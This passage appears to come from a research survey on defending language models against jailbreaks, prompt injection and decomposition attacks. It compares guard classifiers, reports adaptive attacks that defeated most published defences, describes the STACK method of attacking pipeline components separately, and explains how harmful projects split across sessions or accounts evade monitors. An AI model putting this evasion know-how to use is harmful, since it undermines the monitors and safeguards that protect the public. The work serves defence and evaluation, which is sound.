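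Researchers can separate these explanations with a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports AUC for general-purpose Qwen models that judged prompt injections from AgentDojo.

| AgentDojo software | Injections | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
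|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Travel | 7 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Banking | 9 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Slack | 5 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The 32B model beat the 7B model on three of the four sets, but each set had only five to 14 injections, so the exception and some of the gains could be due to chance. A 9B Gemma model did better than Qwen 32B on banking and Slack, so model family also mattered. Llama Guard 3, which was trained to detect other kinds of harm, was of limited use. At a false positive rate of about 10%, it caught 85% of a set of curated violations but only 54% of the injections.

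The best evidence that larger checkers work better comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It trained checkers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same amount of training data and training settings, then compared the share of jailbreaks they caught at fixed false positive rates. Larger checkers consistently caught more. The larger checkers for incoming requests also lost less performance on kinds of jailbreak absent from their training. This comes closer than the other comparisons to isolating size, but larger models in one series also have more general ability, and the jailbreaks were not tuned against each checker individually.

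The same paper shows that a checker can be smaller than its target and still work well. Checkers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the success rate of a varied set of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5% while refusing an additional 0.38% of real conversations. The researchers also tested Sonnet as a checker, with three different prompts and no special training. The trained Haiku checkers caught more jailbreaks than any of these and caused fewer extra refusals, so specialised training helped more than Sonnet's extra size and ability.

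Comparisons between families support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The checker in *GLiGuard* (2026) is 10 to 40 times smaller than its main rivals but came within 1.7 points of the best average score on harmful requests. ShieldGemma-27B, the largest in the comparison, did substantially worse than several smaller checkers. In TRACE, two 8B checkers shared a base model, and the one trained on 2.80 million examples consistently beat the one trained on 1.19 million. They came from different developers, so the amount of data was not the only difference.

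Training can also make a small checker look better than it is, because the attacks used to test it may have been in its training data. In the 2025 study of guardrails, Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of ten models, but its accuracy fell by 57 points on new prompts that were not in any public benchmark.

### Using a larger checker only when needed

A developer can use checkers of different sizes for different requests. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, put a small checker in front of a larger one. Both read the request and the answer together. The small checker, about a third the size of the larger one, screens every conversation, and the larger one decides whether to block those it flags.

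The small checker can therefore be very suspicious without causing many refusals, because a false alarm only leads to a second look. In the tests, it passed about 10% of traffic to the larger checker. If the larger checker costs 1 unit per conversation, the pair costs about

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

Disguised requests remain a problem in this arrangement. If the small checker fails to detect one, the larger checker never examines it, so the whole system misses any attack that the small checker misses. Cunningham and colleagues lowered the small checker's threshold until it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their earlier testing. Human attackers then found serious weaknesses about as often as they had with a single large checker, roughly 0.009 per thousand attempts in both cases. Those rates are based on only five and two weaknesses, and the larger checker in the pair was a newer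 model, so using the small one may still have reduced security.

Another approach is to use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal signals the target produces as it processes a conversation. A probe adds almost no computation, and it can use information the target has already extracted from a disguised request. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes were about as robust as small separate checkers, and that the two made partly different mistakes. Their final system, which flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, uses a probe to screen everything and a probe combined with a separate checker to make the decision.

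Ball and colleagues' theorems apply only to checkers that can't see inside the target, so they don't cover probes. But a harmful meaning may not appear in the target's signals in a form that a simple probe can detect. A larger target also doesn't always make the detector better. *PGuard* (2026), which attaches a detector to Qwen models with 8 to 122 billion parameters, reports that the benefit of a larger model varied by task.

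### An experiment that would separate the three

No published test varies size, general ability and safety training independently. A researcher could start with one model family in at least four sizes and train a checker from each on the same examples. To vary ability at a fixed size, they could use copies of one model saved at different points in its initial training. To vary safety training, they could train identical copies on different numbers of examples of harmful and harmless requests.

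A fair comparison of checkers would need to set each one to the same false positive rate, such as 0.5%, both on real users' requests and on harmless requests that look dangerous. It would use the same target model throughout, give attackers an equal budget against each checker, and have a separate grader score the final answers. Reliably distinguishing a 2% attack success rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 independent attacks per checker, far more than the handful of injections in some existing comparisons.

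The attacks should include plain requests, persuasive jailbreaks and disguised requests that the target model can read. If a checker only needs to recognise harm, even small checkers should do well on all three after enough training, and larger ones should do little better. If reading ability is the limit, small checkers should match large ones on plain requests but do worse on disguised ones, however many training examples they receive.

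The researcher could then replace the target with a more capable one and leave every checker unchanged. People who doubt small checkers would expect more disguised attacks to succeed, because the new target could read more of them. The same design would work for critic models if the target revised its answer after each critic's comments, but the researcher would also have to measure how useful the revised answers were. Chern and colleagues' debates suggest also testing a condition in which the feedback model has itself been jailbroken.

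## How the defences fare when attackers adapt

Most of the evidence for splitting and feedback, including the main tests of AutoDefense and RLM-JB, comes from attacks that researchers had finalised before they tested the defence. Real attackers can study a defence and try again when an attack fails, so a low success rate for old attacks may show only that those attacks were not designed to beat it.

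Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many papers test defences with a reused list of old jailbreaks, or with a general-purpose search that takes no account of the defence. They argue that this makes most published results misleading. They compare jailbreak research with earlier work on image recognition, where researchers kept publishing defences against doctored images and others kept breaking them with variants of known attacks. They think jailbreak research has even lower standards.

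The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Let *s*(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a* against a defence. A static test averages *s*(*a*) over a fixed list of attacks. But a defender facing an attacker with budget *B* needs to know

max *s*(*a*), over all attacks *a* that cost at most *B*.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so an experiment can only show that this maximum is at least as high as the result of the best attack the researchers found. A low result may mean that the defence is strong or that the researchers did not try hard enough.

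### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues selected 12 published defences and attacked each one with the method they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks generated a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because a search that maximises a grader's score can find texts that score highly without defeating the defence.

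The defences fell into four groups. Prompting defences add instructions or repeat the user's request, and training defences change the target's weights. Filtering defences use a checker. Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably come from injected text. Another, Data Sentinel, asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the detector fails to repeat the key.

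| Defence | Kind | Second model or run | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | None | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | None | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | None | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | None | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | None | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | None | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Separate checker | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Separate checker | Above 90% |
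| Model Armor | Filter | Separate checker | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Separate checker | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Separate detector | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Second run of the target | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, for example, the rate was 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the two prompting defences tested there.

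Six of the 12 defences use a second model or a second run, and none splits the user's task into subtasks. The researchers attacked all six with prompt injections, not jailbreaks. The filters, apart from Google's proprietary Model Armor, are small classifiers built in much the same way. The results are therefore strong evidence against small checkers, but they don't cover critics, step-by-step judges such as AutoDefense or large checkers trained against jailbreaks. They also don't cover CaMeL, which doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Five of the study's 14 authors had helped to design CaMeL.

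The attackers' search against the filters used each checker's confidence score as well as its verdict, though a commercial service doesn't have to reveal the score. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They don't regard a defence as secure if an attacker with a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

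People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset also used to test the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using because they stop unsophisticated attacks, but only as part of a larger defence.

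### Attacking a pipeline one component at a time

Stacking several defences should make an attack much harder, because one input has to get past all of them. How much harder depends on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose a pipeline has three components, and a random variation of a request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past each, independently. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt got past all three needs about a billion attempts. An attacker who can see which component stopped each attempt can work on them separately and needs only about 3,000, provided that the three solutions still work when combined.

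McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI tested this kind of attack on their own pipeline. The target was Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off. Smaller models checked the request and the answer, with thresholds again set to refuse 15% of harmless requests. The best checker was Gemma 2 9B with a few examples in its prompt, the same one that had beaten ShieldGemma.

With the prompted Gemma 2 checkers in place, three existing attacks each had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm, a set of dangerous requests with no legitimate use. One of these attacks, persuasive rephrasing, often works by making a request look legitimate, which is difficult with requests like these.

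The researchers then built STACK, which develops a separate attack on each component and combines them. They tested it with two levels of access:

| What the attacker can see | Computing time to develop the attack | Success on ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Which component blocked each request | 507 GPU-hours | 71% |
| Only whether the request was blocked | 15 GPU-hours | 33% |

At $3 an hour per processor, computing would cost about $1,500 for the first version and $45 for the second. Both versions also sent up to 40 rephrasings of each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

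The 71% comes from the best of four final candidates, and the others varied in how well they worked. The checkers still gave some protection, because the parts of the attack interfered with each other. Even against the target with no checkers, STACK succeeded less often than persuasive rephrasing alone.

McKenzie and colleagues developed the second version of the attack on a stand-in pipeline, whose checkers used a different base model and a much simpler prompt. They present the 33% as evidence that an attack can work without direct interaction with the real pipeline. But to save time, they chose the best candidates by testing them on the real pipeline's individual checkers. An attacker without that access would have to send the full pipeline more requests to choose among them. The checkers also checked only finished answers. Many services check an answer while the target model is still generating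 it, and the researchers expect the second version to fail against such a system.

They recommend four precautions:

- Make all refusals look alike, whichever component caused them, for instance by having the target write them.
- Run every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal where it failed.
- Keep the checkers and any closely related models private, and don't offer them as a separate moderation service.
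- Make the checkers different from models that an attacker could use as a stand-in, for example by training them on private data.

The first two precautions address the 71% attack and the last two address the 33% attack, which McKenzie and colleagues consider harder to prevent. With the second precaution, the system can no longer save computation by stopping early. McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in two deployed systems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking their components separately. At the time, Claude Opus 4's interface disclosed which component had blocked a request, and users could infer this for GPT-5.

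### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

Even when an attack succeeds, the answers may be of little use, because disguising a request makes it harder for the target model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues found this with Claude Opus 4. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. A developer who expects a high tax could include it in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

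Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this argument at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. If a model's accuracy is *b* normally and *j* under a jailbreak, the tax is

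(*b* − *j*) / *b*.

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. Even under a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

Much of the difference came from decoding ciphers. In the transcripts the researchers examined, Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. This supports the concern that upgrading the target makes old disguises more useful to attackers. The fallback argument is weakest for the most capable models, whose answers could do the most harm. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case unless they have measured it for the specific model, jailbreak and task.

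The tax remains for some kinds of work. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five sets, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%. The main results use harmless questions in place of dangerous ones and cover only one developer's models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their low tax matters only if an attacker finds another way around them.

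### Constitutional Classifiers under long human testing

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence against the view that every defence fails once attackers adapt. Anthropic writes a constitution that describes allowed and forbidden content, has Claude generate training examples from it, and trains classifiers on those examples. It then pays people to try to break the system, so the attackers can adapt.

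In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A more practical version, which required 23.7% more computation, was tested publicly in February 2025. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 people tried to get it to answer eight questions. No one succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic classed one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and another as borderline. The test was easier than a real attack because participants received instant grades and Anthropic did not update the classifiers while it ran.

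Cunningham and colleagues later found that checking requests and answers separately let attackers disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the request. They replaced the separate checkers with one that reads both, then reduced the computation it needed in two further versions. The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

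| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checkers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One checker reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small checker, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and checker together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

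No one found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of testing the final system, Constitutional Classifiers++. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The savings are clear, but the security improvement is less certain. If the final system were no more secure than the first in the table, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent discoveries. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the reward scheme and questions changed between tests.

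Human testers can also miss jailbreaks that automated attacks find. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. In February 2026, a month after their paper appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that targets the best-defended systems and needs no access to a model's weights.

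Zhu and colleagues ran this attack against Anthropic's deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts on each of three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the attempts avoided a block, though these are evasion rates, not attack success rates. The attack reduced accuracy on the harmless science questions by less than 5%. The results show that a classifier can withstand thousands of hours of human attempts to break it and still fail against an automated search.

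### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that can be broken can still be useful if it makes attacks take more time or effort. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the testers he leads at the AI Security Institute broke every system they tried, but that for some models the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of request, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to break.

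The improvement is uneven. Davies found that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and he attributes the progress to investment in safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

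FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100 between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

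A price of $14,000 would deter many casual attackers but probably not a well-funded group. The price also matters less if the attacker can reuse the jailbreak. Let *F* be the cost of finding it, *c* the cost of each later request and *n* the number of harmful answers it produces before the defender blocks it. The average cost of an answer is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

If *F* is $14,000, the first term is $1,400 for 10 answers but $1.40 for 10,000. A defender can therefore raise the attacker's cost by making jailbreaks harder to find or by blocking them sooner.

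### Updating a defence after an attack

Developers can retrain a checker much more easily than the target model. In 2026, Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse, which led to US export controls and a temporary suspension of the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is for a known attack, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

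Updates can also correct a checker that blocks too much. Researchers complained that Fable 5 would not answer harmless biology questions, which the service passed to a less capable model instead. According to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and changed the training data. The new version blocks 85% fewer harmless queries.

A developer has to notice a successful attack before it can respond. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its answers. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they leave out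 any misuse that both models missed. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Anthropic says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped to improve the other classifiers.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, try to automate the process of learning from attacks. Their system leaves the target's weights unchanged and works as follows:

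1. A small classifier decides whether the user's request is safe. Safe requests go straight to the target.
2. For an unsafe request, a guard model writes a new prompt that summarises the task, identifies the risky parts and explains how to respond. The target receives this instead of the original request, so it isn't exposed to the jailbreak.
3. Another model scores the target's answer for safety.
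4. If the score is too low, the guard model revises its prompt using the recent failures, and the target tries again.

The system stores these attempts in a memory. The developers then fine-tune the guard model on the best examples, so learning from past attacks involves retraining only the guard. In the published tests, the guard's weights were fixed and the system did not use the memory saved from training, although it could still learn from failures on the current request.

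Li and colleagues tested EvoDefense against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that has access only to the system's answers and changes its strategy after each failure. The attack had up to 20 rounds per request. Across four small open models, its success rate was 30.5% to 45.3% without a defence and 5.6% to 11.3% with EvoDefense. The defence also roughly doubled the attacker's effort, raising the average number of rounds from 6–9 to 15–17.

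This result is encouraging, but the guard model had trained on examples of the same attack, aimed at one of the four target models. An attacker with a new method, or more than 20 rounds, might do better. The comparison with SelfDefend is also unreliable. In a separate test on Claude Haiku 4.5, jailbreaks written in advance with AutoDAN-Turbo reportedly succeeded 4.1% of the time with no defence and 73.8% of the time with SelfDefend. A checker that only blocks answers can't raise the success rate, so the researchers may have counted every attack that passed the checker as a success, even if the target refused it.

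## Harmful projects divided into harmless-looking requests

The attacks described so far try to get an answer that the target model should refuse. Some attackers can instead divide a harmful project into requests that are each acceptable, send them separately and combine the answers themselves. This is also decomposition, but the attacker does it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who could ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate conversations without any single question revealing the project.

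A checker that judges one request at a time can't stop someone from splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. Other people send the same requests for ordinary reasons, and the checker treats identical text the same way whoever sends it. A more capable checker wouldn't help, because the harm depends on what the sender does with the answer.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty victims around the world. They split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

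### Measuring what the attacker learns

In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary, such as someone writing a jailbreak, wants the model to produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary wants to learn something, and may learn it from outputs that nobody would forbid. A perfectly robust model would stop the first but could still help the second, so they call robustness insufficient for safety. They compare relying on robustness to an old mistake in data privacy, when organisations removed names from datasets but people could still identify individuals by combining the remaining details.

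Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the attacker's knowledge before and after. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a harmful question before consulting the target model, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*).

With the logarithm alone, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would count the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*′ makes the first rise count 100 times as much, which is appropriate because the attacker ends up knowing the answer only in that case.

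In the experiment, small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters acted as attackers and could query a target model of about 70 billion parameters up to six times. Several checkers screened the exchanges. The questions were 744 multiple-choice items from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and at least one of two checkers had flagged each item as unsafe. The small models gained more information on average by splitting questions than by using PAIR, the automated jailbreak, and they triggered the checkers less often. The advantage held against a target that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

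The attack often failed because a piece lacked the context needed to answer it, even though the researchers had given the attacking models examples of self-contained pieces. The test is also only a proxy for real harm, since experts did not consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous and choosing among four answers is easier than carrying out a project.

### What a guarantee would cost

Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee called information censorship, which limits the expected leakage from each answer to a small amount *ε*, whatever the attacker asks. Over *k* answers, the total is at most *kε* plus a term for how far the answers depend on each other. For example, if that term is zero and a developer will tolerate a total leakage of 1 over 100 answers, each answer may leak at most 0.01. The limit must be lower if the attacker can ask more questions.

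The guarantee also limits how much a harmless user can learn from an answer. A second theorem sets this limit at *ε* plus two other quantities: how uncertain the answer to the user's question would remain to someone who already knew the harmful answer, and how much the model's answer would strengthen an attacker's belief in harmless conclusions. The first of these two quantities is large for a question about cooking, but it may be close to zero for a researcher who studies how to treat a disease and needs much the same knowledge as someone who wants to spread it. The guarantee could therefore make the model nearly useless to that researcher.

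### Information available elsewhere

One reply is that the attacker could have found most of these pieces elsewhere, so the model adds little. The leakage measure accounts for what the attacking model already knew, but not for what it could have found by searching the web.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that for most existing safety tests, web searches and open models without safeguards were enough to complete most of the tasks. The researchers then looked for questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse and strong models can answer. They began with 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology, along with some on cybersecurity.

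On the biology questions, a weak model alone did about as well as random guessing. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best of four jailbreaks. When the weak model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right. Splitting matters most for the models that are best at refusing, since jailbreaks worked better than splitting on some models with weaker safeguards, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

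These questions passed a filter that removed anything the weak models could answer, so the experiment shows that such questions exist but not how common they are. The weak models are also out of date. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with a stronger open model, gpt-oss-120b. Working as an ordinary agent, it solved none of a set of difficult security challenges, but it solved between 36.7% and 40.0% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the overall aim. The reply is reasonable for common knowledge but weak for the hardest tasks, which developers most want to prevent.

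Partial refusals may not prevent this kind of misuse. Liao and colleagues had one model split 600 harmful aims into pieces and combine the answers, and varied only the model that answered the pieces. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models could give more useful help. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the pieces, more than any other model tested, but its remaining answers were among the more useful.

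### Retrieving related requests

A defence that stores earlier requests can try to identify the project behind them. Liao and colleagues built one with two stages. First, a small retrieval model with 22 million parameters searches past requests for those most likely to serve the same purpose as the new one. Then a checker, which they call a guardrail, reads the new request and the retrieved ones together and decides whether the underlying task is harmful. Ordinary retrieval models match requests by meaning and would not connect a request about batteries with one about sensors, so the researchers trained theirs on pairs of requests from the same project.

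The test used harmful and harmless projects that other researchers had already divided into requests. A model reworded each request before the test. Recall is the share of requests from harmful projects that the guardrail flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Guardrail | Recall, 1 related request | Recall, 3 | Recall, 5 | Precision, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 64.4% | 72.0% | 85.9% |
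| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 66.1% | 74.1% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 66.0% | 76.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 53.0% | 58.5% | 95.3% |

Every guardrail detected more harmful projects when it was given more related requests. The largest, a 14B model, had the fewest false positives but missed the most harmful projects. Better retrieval would not have fixed this, since the model's recall reached only 62.3% even when the researchers gave it five requests from the correct project. But the finding rests on one model above 8 billion parameters. The guardrails also gave only verdicts, so the 14B model may recognise harm as well as the smaller ones but have a higher threshold for flagging it.

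Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a different kind of memory. Their system keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests and shows them to a checker. The memory raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a specially tuned 8B checker. An attacker could still raise the false positive rate by mixing in many harmless requests.

Retrieval becomes less accurate when unrelated users make similar requests. Liao and colleagues hid their test requests among 50,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The top result came from the correct project 95.7% of the time. This rate fell to 77.2% when they added, for each test request, five similar ones that served other purposes.

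### TwinGate and anonymous traffic

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the service can't tell who sent anything. Requests from all users arrive in one mixed stream, and the defence has only their text. TwinGate uses two small encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how close two requests are:

1. The first encoder compares the literal meaning of the new request with every stored request. If it finds a near-duplicate, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision.
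2. Otherwise, the second encoder compares purposes. Its training pulled together the pieces of each harmful project and pushed harmless requests away from them. If the new request is close enough to any stored one, TwinGate blocks it.

In tests on projects absent from its training, TwinGate blocked at least one request from about 77% of the harmful projects, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The attacker received between one and two answers, on average, before the first block. In a live test, an automated attack succeeded 99% of the time with no defence and 9% of the time with TwinGate. Rewording every request raised the success rate against TwinGate to 16%, and an attacker who used the second encoder's weights reached 18%.

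Memory limits how many requests TwinGate can store. One graphics processor held about six million, which a service running at TwinGate's top speed of 1,700 requests per second would receive in about an hour. Merging similar records reduced the number of entries to a quarter of the number of requests with little loss of protection, but performance fell sharply when entries were reduced to a tenth.

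### Monitoring agents across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that looks for misuse by agents. A standard monitor first scores each request for suspicion, and the system then groups the request with similar activity from other accounts. Once a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious examples together. About 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

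With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system detected 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while a standard monitor detected 55% at the same false positive rate. The advantage was larger when harmless conversations were only ten times as common. Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system with full access to it. They found ways to keep related requests out of the same group, so the researchers changed how the system searches. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts. The researchers say a determined attacker can still avoid detection.

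Detection also has to come at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated agent conversations. They checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. One monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 95.6% of divided harmful tasks at a false positive rate of at most 10%, but its first flag fell in that period for only 16.6%. The best set-up reached 49.5%.

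Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. An early flag stops the attack, but it is often based on preparatory steps that had not directly caused harm and might also appear in a harmless project. One language model wrote all the conversations and tool results, so the rates may differ with real agents.

### False accusations and privacy

Precision measured in an experiment can be misleading about how many innocent users a defence would wrongly flag. If half the requests in Liao and colleagues' test came from harmful projects, the Llama guardrail's figures would imply that it flagged about 7% of harmless requests. At that rate, about 99% of its flags would be wrong if only one request in 1,000 were harmful. At TwinGate's false-positive rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 500 harmless requests would have one blocked on average.

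Memory can also cause a new kind of mistake, in which TwinGate blocks a request because it resembles a stranger's earlier one. The sender has no way to know this. Warning or banning the sender would be much harder to justify than refusing one answer. Liao and colleagues present their own system as a tool for monitoring and deciding which cases need attention, not as a complete defence.

Monitors sometimes flag people whose harmful requests the agent refused. In most of Pramod and colleagues' comparisons, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Such flags could send a conversation to human reviewers even though the refusal had already prevented the harm. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users.

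All these systems also keep records of what people ask, which may include health problems, legal trouble or unpublished work. A service would need rules on consent, how long it keeps the records and who may search them. Deleting records sooner protects users better, but it also makes it easier for attackers to avoid detection by spacing out their requests.

### Accounts that cannot be linked

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask what any defence could achieve against an attacker whose accounts the service can't connect. They imagine two worlds with identical requests, accounts and timing. In one, a single person collects all the answers. In the other, several unrelated people each receive one. No model, however capable, can tell these worlds apart by analysing the requests.

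The defence then has to block harmless users along with the attacker. If the attacker tries each request once and nothing distinguishes it from harmless requests for the same thing, the lowest possible attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *B* is the number of harmless requests the defence blocks and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The researchers' set of 91 programming tasks needs 365 pieces in all. With one harmless request for each piece, stopping every attack means blocking one piece per task, or about 25% of those harmless requests.

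Retries make the attacker more likely to succeed. Suppose a task needs four pieces and each request has an independent 50% chance of getting through. The attacker succeeds 6% of the time with one try per piece and 88% with five.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including an adapted TwinGate, against 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and always with two. TwinGate had done much better in an earlier test, probably because most of the harmless requests in that test did not ask for the same things as the attacker.

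A defence can work better if harmless users return under stable accounts while attackers keep opening new ones, because the service can then be more cautious with newcomers. That caution burdens new users, and the advantage disappears once attackers can retry freely. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks would reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users.
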